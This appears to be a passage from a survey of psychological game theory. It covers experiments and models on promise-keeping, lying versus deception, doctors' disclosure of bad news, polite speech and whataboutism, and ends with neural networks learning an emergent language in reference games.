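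In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) later replaced free writing with a single ready-made promise, which Bob could send or withhold. People then behaved much as they did without messages. If Bob sends the ready-made promise and doesn't roll, he has broken his word just as if he had written the promise himself, so a simple dislike of lying should have led him to keep it. The guilt account can explain why the ready-made promises had little effect, because they did not raise expectations either.

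### Does the choice cause the belief?

The Bobs who rolled may have assumed that Ann expected what they had already decided to do. Psychologists call the tendency to assume that others think as we do the false consensus effect. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) notes that the assumption can be rational, despite the effect's name. If people tend to have similar inclinations, Bob's own inclination is evidence about other people's.

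*Testing guilt aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2010) avoided this problem by telling people their partners' guesses, in a game where one person divides some money and in two trust games. In all three, the correlation between the partner's guess and the decider's generosity was close to zero. If guilt aversion were as strong as the earlier correlations suggested, people who learned that their partners expected a lot should have given more. But nobody in these experiments had promised anything, so the results don't show whether people care about expectations they have raised themselves.

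### Switching partners after the promise

Vanberg designed an experiment that separates a promise from the expectation it creates. In Jena, 192 students exchanged short messages in pairs before they knew which of the two would make a decision. A random draw gave one of them the choice between keeping 14 euros and rolling the die, on the same terms as in the American experiment. In half the pairs, Vanberg replaced the other student with someone from another pair. The person deciding knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the new partner didn't know that a switch had happened.

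A recipient who had received a promise therefore expected just as much after a switch as before, and the decider knew this. If people want to avoid disappointing others, they should treat such a recipient equally well whoever made the promise. If they want to keep their own word, they should treat her better when the promise was theirs. Deciders who had themselves promised to roll behaved as follows:

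| Partner | Decider rolled | Decider's estimate of the partner's expectation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| A new partner with a promise from someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| A new partner with no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

Switching to a new partner who had also received a promise lowered the share of deciders who rolled by 19 percentage points, but hardly changed what deciders thought their partners expected. In one of Vanberg's statistical models, raising the decider's estimate of that expectation from 0 to 1 is associated with a 43-point higher chance of rolling, so the gap of 0.04 between the first two rows accounts for less than 2 of the 19 points. The last two rows also fit poorly with the guilt account. Deciders knew that a new partner with a promise expected more than one without, but were hardly more likely to roll for her.

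Vanberg allows that people may keep promises to avoid feeling guilty. They may feel guilty about breaking their word whether or not anyone was counting on it.

Another experiment with the same kind of game supports the same conclusion. Some messages never reached the other player, so they couldn't have raised her expectations. Among the people who wrote these messages, 39% of those who had made a promise acted in a trustworthy way, compared with 11% of those who had written something else. Part of that gap may exist because trustworthy people write more promises. When messages did arrive, the figures were 59% and 45%, so reaching the other player made a difference even when the message contained no promise.

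### Changing expectations while the promise stays the same

Vanberg's switch also separated the two people who had talked. Someone might care a lot about expectations he raised himself but very little about those raised by a stranger. To test this, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, kept the pairs together and varied what the recipient could reasonably expect.

The experiment involved 280 students in Los Angeles. One player, the giver, could write a message to the recipient, who then chose whether to stay in the game or leave, in which case each got 2 dollars. The giver started with 14 dollars and could give up to 4, in whole dollars, and the recipient got 3 dollars for each one she gave. After the recipient had decided to stay, a random device determined whether the giver could give anything. A reliable device allowed it five times in six, and an unreliable one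 only once in six. Both players knew which device was in use, but when the giver chose, only she knew whether it had allowed her to give. A giver who was free to give therefore had the same options and had made the same promise with either device, and the two situations differed only in how much the recipient expected to receive.

Givers who had made a promise gave recipients an average of 7.08 dollars with the reliable device and 6.48 with the unreliable one. The difference is statistically significant but small. These givers thought that recipients expected 7.18 dollars with the reliable device and 1.28 with the unreliable one. So when they thought recipients expected 5.90 dollars more, they gave 60 cents more, or about ten cents for each extra dollar expected. Among givers who had made no promise, the device made no significant difference.

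The givers were also wrong about what their partners expected. With the reliable device, recipients of a promise expected only about 3.40 dollars, less than half of what givers supposed. The recipients were too pessimistic, since they stood to receive about 5.90 dollars on average. Because both sides held mistaken beliefs, this was not a psychological equilibrium, but expectations still affected what the givers did.

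Ederer and Stremitzer propose that people are guilt-averse only about expectations that their own promise supports. Their formula multiplies guilt by μ, which is 1 if the giver has promised and 0 otherwise. This would explain why Ellingsen and colleagues found no effect of expectations where nobody had promised, and why Vanberg's deciders ignored promises made by other people. When Ederer and Stremitzer fitted a version of the formula to 104 givers who had sometimes promised and sometimes not, just under half showed no guilt aversion. About a quarter gave enough to avoid guilt entirely, and the rest accepted some guilt to keep more money.

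The evidence that guilt depends on a promise is weaker than the evidence that expectations matter after a promise. Givers chose whether to promise, so those who did may already have cared more about expectations. The effect of the device was significantly larger after a promise than after no message, but not significantly larger than after a message without a promise. Each giver also made a choice for both devices, which might have prompted her to give different answers, but a separate experiment that avoided this produced similar results.

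### One-sided promises and agreements

In May 2019, 226 students in Rome played Charness and Dufwenberg's original game with Vanberg's switch added. Only Bob could write, and only once. Bobs who had made a promise rolled 74% of the time for the Ann they had promised, 70% for a new Ann who had received a promise from someone else, and 59% for a new Ann who had received no promise. These results are the opposite of Vanberg's. The Bobs honoured strangers' promises almost as often as their own, and they rolled less often when they thought the new Ann expected less.

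The results may differ because the participants communicated differently. Vanberg's students wrote back and forth before they knew who would decide, so they could strike a deal in which each promised to roll if chosen. In Rome, Bob sent a single message, so he could make a promise but not reach an agreement. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Promises or Agreements?* and found that people were most inclined to keep a promise when the other person had made one in return. People may therefore feel committed mainly to agreements, and keep one-sided promises because of what they believe the other person expects.

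This doesn't resolve every discrepancy. Another researcher repeated Vanberg's experiment and did find guilt aversion, but an experiment that changed the odds of a switch again supported commitment and not guilt. The mix of motives may also differ between groups. In *Guilt aversion and moral commitment*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2024) found that men were more guilt-averse than women in a game like Vanberg's, and that moral commitment explained more of what women did. The experiments so far give no reason to think that one motive explains every promise.

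### Lies about facts

A speaker can make a promise true by keeping it, but she can't change a fact she reports, so experiments on lying use reports of facts to isolate the temptation to misreport. In the best-known design, people roll a die in private and report the number, and the experimenter pays them according to the report. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but the experimenter knows how often each number should come up. If people cared only about money, everyone would report the number that pays most.

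In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 experiments, with more than 44,000 participants, in which people could earn more by lying. On average, people gave up about three quarters of the possible gain. Uri Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel (2018) had participants draw a number from 1 to 10 and paid them more for reporting a higher number. Among those who lied, the most common lie was to claim a 10, but some people claimed a smaller number that was still higher than the one they drew.

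If people are equally averse to all lies, that can explain why some stay honest, but it doesn't explain these partial lies, because anyone willing to lie might as well claim the highest number. An aversion that grows with the size of the lie could explain them. So could a wish to look honest, since an 8 arouses less suspicion than a 10.

Martin Dufwenberg and Martin A. Dufwenberg built a psychological game on this wish in 2018. A person who sees the number x and reports y has the payoff

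y − θ × E[max(y − x, 0) | y]

The second part is her sensitivity θ multiplied by the average exaggeration that an audience expects after hearing y. The audience may be the experimenter, and it doesn't have to act. Complete honesty is not an equilibrium, because if the audience believed that everyone was honest, a high report would raise no suspicion and everyone would be free to make one.

A small case shows what can happen instead. Nine people each draw 0, 1 or 2 dollars, three people drawing each amount, and θ is 4. Suppose they report as follows:

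| Drew | Say 0 | Say 1 | Say 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 person | 1 person | 1 person |
| 1 | none | 3 people | none |
| 2 | none | none | 3 people |

Of the four people who say 2, one has exaggerated by 2 dollars. The audience can't tell which, so on average it suspects each of them of exaggerating by half a dollar, and each gets a payoff of 2 − 4 × ½ = 0. Of the four who say 1, one has exaggerated by a dollar, so the average suspicion is a quarter of a dollar and each gets 1 − 4 × ¼ = 0. People who say 0 also get 0, since nobody can suspect them of exaggerating. No report is better than any other, so this is an equilibrium, and it includes a partial lie. If fewer people falsely claimed 2, the claim would look less suspicious and more people would want to make it.

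The honest people who drew 2 dollars suffer as much from suspicion as the liar who also reports 2. People in this model don't mind lying itself, so someone who drew nothing and reports 2 would be content if nobody suspected her. In Kiryl Khalmetski and Dirk Sliwka's 2019 model, people want to be thought honest and also dislike lying itself, some more than others. The audience in this model cares about how likely it is that a person lied, not about the size of the lie. Partial lies still occur if people care enough about their reputation, because the highest report attracts the most liars and so becomes the most suspicious.

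If people care about seeming honest, and don't just dislike lying, they should tell fewer partial lies when the experimenter can see the true number, because a partial lie then disguises nothing. Gneezy and colleagues found that they did. They also found that partial lies were more common when the highest number was less likely to come up, so that a claim to have drawn it was harder to believe. Abeler and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

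Promises seem to depend less on an outside audience. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repeat of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, designed to remove any concern about what an outside observer might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. But the person who receives a promise is already an audience for it, while a die roll's only audience is usually the experimenter.

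### Lying without deceiving

Suppose a friend always says "five minutes" when she means ten. You know her habit, so you expect her in ten minutes, and her untrue statement doesn't mislead you. If one day she says "five minutes" and means it, you will still expect her in ten and won't be ready when she arrives, even though she told the truth.

Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) makes the distinction between lying and deception precise. A statement is a lie or not depending on the accepted meaning of the words and what the speaker knows, while whether it deceives depends on how the listener interprets it. Sobel also treats harm separately, because a false belief need not make anyone worse off.

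The law makes similar distinctions. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) points out that the American securities regulator can penalise a company for a material misstatement even without evidence that any investor relied on it. In a private lawsuit, damages usually depend on the loss that the statement caused. Consumer law can also treat a statement as misleading because of what it leaves out, even if every word is true.

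The guilt and commitment accounts of promises differ in a similar way. In the commitment account, a person cares whether her actions match her words, while in the guilt account she cares what the other person came to expect. Bertomeu and Cheynel combine a concern for the words and a concern for the listener's beliefs in a single payoff and work out what happens as each becomes stronger.

### A cost for lying and a cost for deceiving

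Sally, the job applicant, now wants to report her ability to Rayco, and she is better off the more highly he thinks of her. Her true ability is θ, which no longer stands for guilt. She doesn't observe it perfectly but has a private impression of it, s. The language she must use is imperfect too. If she followed its rules exactly she would report s + x, where x is a discrepancy that she knows and Rayco doesn't. For example, s might be what she can really do, and s + x what her grades and job titles show. All these quantities vary from person to person according to normal, bell-shaped distributions. Sally's payoff from making the report r is

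P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ|s])²

- P(r) is Rayco's estimate of her ability after he reads the report.
- The lying cost grows with the gap between her report and the one that the language prescribes, and c sets its size.
- The deception cost grows with the gap between Rayco's estimate and her own best estimate of her ability, E[θ|s], and e sets its size.

Suppose s is 3 and x is 2, because her grades overstate her ability. The truthful report is 5, but if Rayco took it at face value, he would overrate her. A report of 3, taken at face value, would give him the right idea, but it would be a lie. She can't avoid both lying and misleading him unless her grades match her ability.

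The lying cost depends only on the facts and the words. The deception cost depends on what Rayco believes and, unlike guilt, counts underestimates as well as overestimates. Bertomeu and Cheynel mention that P(r) can also stand for an action, such as a price that investors pay. If Rayco's estimate matters only because it sets Sally's wage, this is an ordinary signalling game. If she simply doesn't want to mislead him, it is a psychological game with the same equations.

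To find an equilibrium, suppose that Rayco's estimate follows a straight line, P(r) = β₀ + βr. The number β is how much his estimate rises for each extra point in the report. Sally raises her report until a further increase would no longer pay:

β − c(r − s − x) − eβ(P(r) − λs) = 0

The first term is what she gains in Rayco's opinion, and the other two are the increases in her lying cost and her deception cost. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how reliable her private impression is, so her own best estimate is λs. Solving for r gives a report that contains a constant, a multiple of s, and a share c/(c + eβ²) of the discrepancy x. She passes on the whole discrepancy if e is zero, and removes more of it the larger e is compared with c.

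Rayco knows that Sally reports in this way, and he works out how much of the variation in reports reflects real ability. In equilibrium his β must be right given how she reports, and her report must be best given his β. Combining the two conditions leaves one equation:

−eβ² + β(eλ − cΔ) + c = 0

Here Δ is the variance of literally truthful reports divided by the variance of ability, so a noisier language has a larger Δ. If c is positive, the equation has exactly one positive solution.

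When λ = 1 and Δ = 2, Sally knows her ability exactly, and the language adds as much random variation as there is in ability. With c = 1 and e = 1, the equation becomes β² + β − 1 = 0, so β is about 0.62. The table gives this case and three others.

| c | e | β | Share of x passed on | Average exaggeration | Rayco's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
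| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% | 0.62 | 28% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 28% | 0.81 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.62 | 72% | 0.15 | 28% |

The last column is the variance that remains after Rayco reads the report, as a share of the variance before. The average exaggeration is how far reports exceed s on average. Here it equals β/c because the discrepancy x averages zero. If the language itself tends to be flattering, the average exaggeration is β/c plus the average of x.

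### Why the two costs pull in opposite directions

In the first three rows, the deception cost rises while the lying cost stays the same. Sally removes more of the misleading discrepancy from her report, so Rayco learns more from it and gives it more weight. Each extra point she claims then raises his estimate of her ability by more, so she also exaggerates more. The deception cost doesn't discourage this exaggeration, because Rayco expects it and subtracts it. If Sally stopped exaggerating, he would still subtract the usual amount and underrate her.

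Between the third and fourth rows, the lying cost rises from 1 to 4. Sally therefore stays closer to what the language prescribes, and her average exaggeration falls from 0.81 to 0.15. But the language prescribes s + x, which includes the discrepancy, so she also passes on more of that misleading discrepancy. Rayco therefore gives her report less weight, and his remaining uncertainty rises from 5% to 28%.

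The second and fourth rows have the same β because e and c affect it only through their ratio. Multiplying both costs by four cuts the exaggeration to a quarter but leaves Rayco exactly as well informed. If there is no deception cost, β is 1/Δ whatever the lying cost is, so heavier fines for literal untruths would reduce exaggeration without making Rayco better informed.

As the lying cost shrinks towards zero while the deception cost stays fixed, Rayco comes to learn everything Sally knows, but Sally's exaggeration and losses grow without limit. If the lying cost is exactly zero, her best report satisfies P(r) = λs + 1/e, so she always wants Rayco to overrate her by 1/e. A listener whose estimates are right on average can't overrate everyone, so the only straight-line equilibrium is babbling. Sally can still convey rough information by naming a broad range of ability, as in ordinary cheap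 talk. Even a tiny lying cost prevents this breakdown, because it rises as her report moves further from the truth, until more exaggeration is no longer worthwhile.

Sally and Rayco would therefore choose different rules. Rayco wants a high deception cost and a low lying cost. A higher deception cost always hurts Sally. If the deception cost is low, a higher lying cost helps her because it restrains exaggeration that gains her nothing on average. If the deception cost is high, she prefers a moderate lying cost, since a high one punishes her for correcting the language. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that combining a very high deception cost with a lying cost of λ/σₓ, where σₓ is the standard deviation of the discrepancy, makes her report almost fully informative with the smallest expected loss to her. That loss is close to λσₓ. In the example, if ability has a variance of 1, λ/σₓ and λσₓ are both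 1.

Courts and colleagues often judge the two offences together and are lenient about an untruth that couldn't have fooled anyone. To represent this, Bertomeu and Cheynel subtract a further term from the payoff:

(k/2)(r − s − x)(P(r) − E[θ|s])

If a report is both inflated and misleading in Sally's favour, both brackets are positive and she pays more. If this is the only penalty, she passes on exactly half of the discrepancy, whatever the size of k, and β is 0.71 in the example. When k² equals 4ce, all three penalties combine into a single square:

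½[√c(r − s − x) + √e(P(r) − E[θ|s])]²

The penalty is now zero if the two parts cancel. When her grades make her look better than she is, Sally can report less than the language prescribes, and this untruth offsets any remaining overestimate. With a very high deception cost and k close to this limit, her report becomes almost fully informative and her expected loss approaches zero.

These results cover only linear reports and estimates, and Bertomeu and Cheynel leave open whether other equilibria could do better. They also don't estimate how large either cost is for real speakers. The experiments on promises suggest that the size of each cost would vary with the situation, since the students in Jena responded mainly to having given their word and those in Rome mainly to what their partners expected.

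## How do feelings and image shape what people say?

In the models of promises and lies, what a listener believes matters mostly because of money or honesty. For someone waiting for a medical result, beliefs also matter because they affect how he feels. *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) cites two studies in which 40% of high-risk patients declined a genetic test for breast and ovarian cancer, and 57% declined to learn their result for a type of colon cancer. The results were free, immediate and anonymous, and could have helped them choose what to do. Fear of bad news is the most likely reason they refused.

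A doctor who cares about a patient has to consider his hopes as well as his treatment. In *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) asked how much she should tell him when his payoff depends on what he believes about his future. They used the 1989 theory of psychological games to work out what he infers from what he hears, and showed that a payoff function based only on people's choices isn't enough to answer the question.

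### When does silence give the news away?

Kőszegi (2006), in *Emotional Agency*, gives doctor and patient the same payoff, so that they have no conflict of interest:

w × (the health he expects) + (1 − w) × (the health he will have)

The weight of feelings, w, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a test has three equally likely results, which mean a future health of 9, 6 or 3, and there is no treatment to choose. The doctor can show the patient his result or say nothing, but she can't fake a result.

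If the doctor always has the result, she can't hide bad news by staying silent. Suppose the patient thought silence meant either a 6 or a 3. He would expect 4.5, so a doctor who saw a 6 would do better to show it. Silence can then only mean a 3, and the patient can infer the bad news. Caplin and Leahy proved this for two possible results, and Kőszegi extended the proof to a continuous range.

Now suppose that half the time the doctor has no result, and can't prove that she has none. If she hides only the 3s, a silent doctor has no result three times out of four and a 3 the rest of the time. The patient therefore expects ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 3 = 5.25 when she is silent. That is better than if she showed a 3 and worse than if she showed a 6, so she hides the 3s and shows the rest.

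The doctor's silence helps the patient with the bad result, who gains 2.25 points of hope. But patients whose doctors really know nothing now expect 5.25 when they should expect 6. There are three of them for every patient she spares, so together they also lose 2.25 points. If hope rises linearly with expected health and patients understand what silence means, withholding news only moves hope from one patient to another.

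Treatment gives the doctor a reason to speak. Suppose that w is ½ and that a patient who hears nothing will not seek treatment, because it would harm him if he were well. If going untreated lowers the outcome of a patient with a 3 by 1 point, he expects 4.75 when she hides his result and ends up with 2. The average, 3.375, is higher than the 3 he would get from the truth, so she stays silent. If going untreated lowers his outcome by 3 points, he ends up with 0. Even if he took her silence to mean that she had no result, he would expect at most 5. The average would then be at most 2.5, so she tells him. Kőszegi finds that people in the doctor's position may therefore reveal good news and very bad news but hide news in between. A wife might not tell her husband that he is slightly irresponsible, but be blunt if his irresponsibility threatens the marriage.

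### Advice the patient can't check

A doctor often cannot prove her judgment and can only recommend a course of care. Suppose that aggressive treatment is right for cancer patients with a reasonable chance of survival and palliative care is right for the others. A patient who is advised to have aggressive treatment then infers that there is hope, and Kőszegi shows that the doctor will recommend it too often.

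Suppose the prognosis is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and treatment is the better choice above 50. The wrong choice lowers the patient's health by 2 points for each point between the prognosis and 50. If w is ⅓, then under Kőszegi's equilibrium condition the doctor recommends treatment to everyone above 38. A patient at 38 who accepts it loses 24 points of health but hopes for 48 points more. Since health counts twice as much as hope, the loss and the gain balance.

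The patient knows that the doctor does this, so he discounts the good news. Average health falls from 50 to 48.6, and average hope falls with it, because correct beliefs match outcomes on average. With a w of ¼, both would be 49.3. The more feelings matter, the worse the patient feels on average. He would be healthier and more hopeful if the doctor could commit to recommending treatment only above 50, or if she didn't care about his feelings. This holds only if the patient understands that her advice is slanted. A patient who took every recommendation at face value would gain from the slanted advice if he cared enough about hope.

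The patient's feelings are about his health, while the 1989 theory covers beliefs about what other players do. Kőszegi therefore defined a separate kind of equilibrium, but notes that psychological equilibrium gives the same predictions. The patient's beliefs about his health after hearing the doctor depend on his beliefs about her strategy.

### Deciding in advance what to tell

Many people dread bad news more than they enjoy good news. Kőszegi calls this information aversion in an earlier paper. Such people can be better off, on average, knowing less.

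Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, study an adviser who commits to a disclosure rule before she knows the news. If her listener dislikes information in itself but can use it, she never needs to do more than recommend an action. In an earlier version, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015) give the example of a speaker who, just before a talk, may not want to hear about typos in the slides unless there is a laptop at hand to fix them.

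The earlier version also works out a doctor's best rule for a patient with the payoff

k × q(1 − q) − (average squared gap between his treatment and the ideal one)

Here q is the probability he gives to being ill. The first part is largest when he is most unsure, so k measures how much comfort he takes in not knowing. The ideal treatment is 0 for a healthy patient and 1 for an ill one, but the strongest treatment available may be below 1. If that limit is 0.4, k is ¼, and 40 of 100 patients are ill, the best rule is to tell 50 of the 60 healthy patients that they need no treatment, and to recommend the strongest treatment to the 40 ill patients and the other 10 healthy ones, chosen at random. A patient who is recommended treatment is then 80% likely to be ill, which leaves him some hope.

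The average payoff is −0.140 under this rule, −0.144 if the doctor tells everyone the truth, and −0.180 if she tells nobody anything. The false alarms are only slightly better than honesty in this case, and silence is clearly worse. Schweizer and Szech (2016), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, likewise find that tests which reveal only part of the truth are typically best for patients who are afraid of the result. But a doctor who already knows that a patient is well would rather tell him, so something has to hold her to the rule, such as a test designed to give only these two results.

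### Why say "It wasn't terrible"?

So far the speaker has cared about the listener's feelings but not about what he thinks of her. People usually care about both in conversation. In *Disliking to disagree*, for example, Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026) study what a speaker discloses when she dislikes perceived disagreement with a listener whose initial opinions differed from hers.

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, apply such motives to politeness. Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Her payoff from the message m is

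ω₁ × ln P(s | m) + ω₂ × E[V(s) | m] + ω₃ × ln P(φ | m) − C(m)

- P(s | m) is the probability Bob gives to the poem's true quality, s, after hearing her. This part rewards her for being informative.
- E[V(s) | m] is how good he then thinks the poem was, on average. This part rewards kindness.
- P(φ | m) is the probability he gives to her having a certain mix of motives, φ, such as caring about both honesty and kindness. This part is her image.
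- C(m) is the effort of saying m, which grows with the number of words. The three weights ω add up to 1.

Suppose the poem deserves no hearts out of three. These invented numbers show how the parts combine, with equal weights and no penalty for effort. Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that the poem deserves no hearts if Ann says "terrible", 30% if she says "not terrible" and 10% if she says "amazing". He thinks there is a 50% chance that she cares about both honesty and kindness if she says "not terrible", and 10% otherwise.

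| Ann's word | Informative | Kind | Image | Average of the first two | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | −0.22 | 0.2 | −2.30 | −0.01 | −0.77 |
| not terrible | −1.20 | 1.2 | −0.69 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| amazing | −2.30 | 2.4 | −2.30 | 0.05 | −0.73 |

Without the image part of her payoff, Ann does almost equally well with the truth, the white lie or the vague answer. When the image part is included, the vague answer is clearly the best. Ann can't be both honest and kind about a terrible poem, but a vague answer shows Bob that she would like to be both.

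To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say. Each read 12 short scenarios, which combined four levels of quality with three goals (to be informative, kind, or both). They chose "It was" or "It wasn't", and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". As predicted, when the work was bad, people chose "It wasn't" more often if the goal was to be both kind and informative than if it was only one of these.

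The full model explained 97% of the variation in how often people chose each answer. It explained 92% without the image part, 96% without the kindness part, and 83% with the informative part alone. These percentages hardly separate the best models, and a high figure is easy to reach because many answers were almost never chosen. A stricter comparison, which penalises models for flexibility, favoured the full model over the next best by a factor of at least 50,000. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "It wasn't terrible" and "It wasn't bad" when the work deserved no hearts.

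When people were told to be both informative and kind, the best-fitting weights were 0.36 for information, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for image. Taken literally, these weights mean tact has more to do with looking considerate than with making Bob feel better. But nobody had mentioned Ann's image to the participants, and Yoon and colleagues inferred the weights from the same answers the model had to explain. The weight on image was even higher, at 0.62, for people told only to be informative. The participants were choosing words for a fictional Ann, so their own reputations were not at stake. The experiment is good evidence that informativeness and kindness alone can't explain these answers, but weaker evidence that the missing goal is image.

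Yoon and colleagues present their model as a rational speech act model rather than a psychological game. In such models, speaker and listener reason about each other for a fixed number of rounds. All three weighted parts of Ann's payoff depend on Bob's beliefs, though the informative part could also represent the practical use he makes of the truth. The image part is closest to the earlier examples, since Ann cares what Bob thinks of her just as Bernheim's conformists care what onlookers think of their taste.

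The model lacks an equilibrium. Bob interprets Ann's words as if she cared only about informing him and being kind, and he never suspects her of managing her image. In a psychological equilibrium, he would know that she was, and "It wasn't terrible" might impress him less. Yoon and colleagues mention that the model could include this further round of reasoning, but they think people reserve it for "very special relationships".

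Some polite wording may also be habit. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* combines the speaker's own payoff with what her community expects, and tests this using an artificial language in which the most common form was not always the most effective. In the baseline condition, speakers favoured the form that made them more likely to succeed.

### Offensive speech and the ready excuse

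People are less careful with listeners whose good opinion they don't want, such as political opponents. The prospect of condemnation restrains them. In *Whataboutism*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2026) ask what happens to this restraint when offenders can answer, "What about the time your side did it?"

The model has two rival camps. A member of one camp gets a chance to say something offensive about the other. If he does, someone drawn at random from either camp can condemn him or let it pass. If that person lets it pass, another gets the same choice, and so on until somebody objects. People who let their own camp's offence pass risk being condemned too.

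The pleasure of giving offence, or of backing it, is uniformly distributed across people between 0 and g. Being condemned by the next person lowers a person's payoff by 1, and anyone who refrains or condemns his own side gets 0. Since g is greater than 1, some people will offend even if they are certain to be condemned. The offended camp's hurt is uniformly distributed between 0 and b, and its members condemn with probability λb, where λ is larger when it is easier to speak up across the divide.

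Suppose at first that there is no answer to condemnation. Let x be the share of the offending camp who refrain, or who condemn their own side when their turn comes. The next person is equally likely to belong to either camp, so the expected cost of offending is ½λb + ½x. People refrain if their pleasure is less than this, which makes x equal to the cost divided by g. Solving for x gives

x = λb / (2g − 1)

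With λ = 0.4, b = 1.5 and g = 1.5, this is 0.6 / 2, or 30%. It is always above zero. So far the game is ordinary.

Now let an offender answer critics from the other camp. He tries to recall an occasion, at least as sensitive as this one, when someone in the critic's camp gave offence and nobody in that camp objected. If he succeeds, the condemnation costs him nothing. Criticism from his own camp still costs him 1. He can choose what kind of occasion to look for, but which episode comes to mind is a matter of luck. His chance of success is

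(1 − x) × λb / (λb + x)

The first factor is the chance that the rival had given offence at all. The second is the chance that the person who finally objected came from the offended side. Both depend on how everyone is expected to behave, which makes the game psychological even if no one is easily hurt. These expectations take the place of a shared memory of who did what and who kept quiet.

If 30% refrain, a rebuttal fails 53% of the time. Outside criticism now hurts only when the rebuttal fails, so the share who refrain drops to 53% of 30%, or 16%. But if only 16% refrain, the other camp has more unpunished offences to point to, so rebuttals fail less often.

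| Share expected to refrain | Chance that a rebuttal fails | Share who then refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 16% |
| 16% | 34% | 10% |
| 10% | 23% | 7% |

The figures keep falling, and the only equilibrium is zero. Everyone gives offence, nobody condemns their own side, and every outside critic is successfully rebutted.

Restraint can survive if λb is greater than 2(g − 1), in which case

x = λb / (2g − 1) × (λb − 2g + 2)

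If g is 1.2 instead of 1.5, for example, 43% of people refrain without rebuttals and 9% with them. Complete breakdown is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If a few people began to refrain, rebuttals would fail more often and others would refrain too.

Eliaz and Spiegler represent polarisation by raising g and b in the same proportion, so that people both enjoy giving offence more and take more offence. Starting from g = 1.2, a 10% rise lowers the share who refrain from offending from 43% to 40% if there are no rebuttals. With rebuttals, the share falls from 9% to less than 1%, and a rise of just over 11% ends restraint altogether. Stronger feelings bring more criticism from outside, but they also create more people on both sides who will offend however much they are criticised. Each side can then use the other's offences as an excuse for its own. Restraint disappears first on the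 least sensitive occasions. For example, a speaker's own side may still condemn an insult to a soldier on Memorial Day after it has stopped doing so in an ordinary week.

This result is theoretical, and Eliaz and Spiegler offer no data on how often people use such rebuttals or how well they work. It depends heavily on the assumption that a successful rebuttal removes the whole penalty of outside criticism. If onlookers think worse of an offender who changes the subject, criticism could still restrain offenders somewhat. The model's critics also keep condemning at the same rate even when every rebuttal succeeds, but real critics might give up, or might start by condemning their own side to make themselves harder to rebut.

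An experimenter could test the central assumption by showing people the same offensive remark and the same criticism, with and without a counter-accusation, and asking how much blame the speaker deserves. To test the effect on behaviour, the experimenter could vary whether participants know of a similar offence that the other camp let pass, then count how many post an insult and how many rebuke someone on their own side. An increase in insults could be plain retaliation. If people are instead using the offence as an excuse, it should do little to license insults once the offender's own camp has condemned it. An offence that went uncondemned should license insults only on occasions that are equally or less sensitive. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 2026 experiment by Gift and Lastra-Anadón on how context affects sensitivity to offensive speech, which is relevant to ranking the occasions for such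 a test.

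## How can keeping to language habits be written into the payoffs?

Guilt, a dislike of lying and a wish to look considerate can all change what a speaker says, but they don't help a listener work out which cup she means by "pale". In the game with two cups and two words, ordinary English and reversed English give the same payoffs. The tie would break if people had some reason to use words in the usual way. Sally's lying cost works a little like this, because it grows as her report moves away from the one the language prescribes. But a language with one prescribed report for each fact doesn't fit the cups, since people call a cream cup "white" on some days and "pale" on others.

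Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020), in *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, express language habits as probabilities and make them part of the payoff. The speaker and listener get nothing unless they understand each other, and if they do, each gets more for staying closer to habit. Kang and colleagues say they draw on psychological game theory because these payoffs reflect prior beliefs about strategies as well as the outcome. It is debatable, though, whether a habit is a belief in the theory's sense.

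### Learning by trial and reward

The speaker and listener in this work are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a large set of numbers. Kang and colleagues train them in a reference game from *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018). In each round, both networks receive images of two computer-generated objects, which come in eight colours and five shapes, but only the speaker's input identifies the target. The speaker sends a message of up to five symbols from an alphabet of 17, and the listener picks an object. Both get a reward R of 1 if the pick is right and 0 if wrong.

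The symbols start with no meaning, like the A's and B's that laboratory players learned to use in 1998. After each round, the training method adjusts the two networks so as to increase

R × log S₀(m | c) for the speaker

R × log L₀(t | m, C) for the listener

Here S₀(m | c) is the probability that the speaker sends the message m for the target c, and L₀(t | m, C) is the probability that the listener picks t from the candidates C after receiving m. A success makes the same message and pick more likely next time. A failure makes both expressions zero, so an unsuccessful message becomes less likely as successful ones become more likely. Early in training, a further penalty keeps the networks from settling on a few messages before they have tried others. Training lasts a million rounds.

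Because the two networks view the target from different angles, they can't succeed just by matching pixels and have to develop messages about features such as colour. These messages are often ambiguous. According to *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a survey of such experiments, Lazaridou and colleagues had already found a great deal of ambiguity when networks learned from raw images instead of ready-made lists of attributes. In Kang and colleagues' version, the speaker network sends almost identical messages for red and magenta objects.

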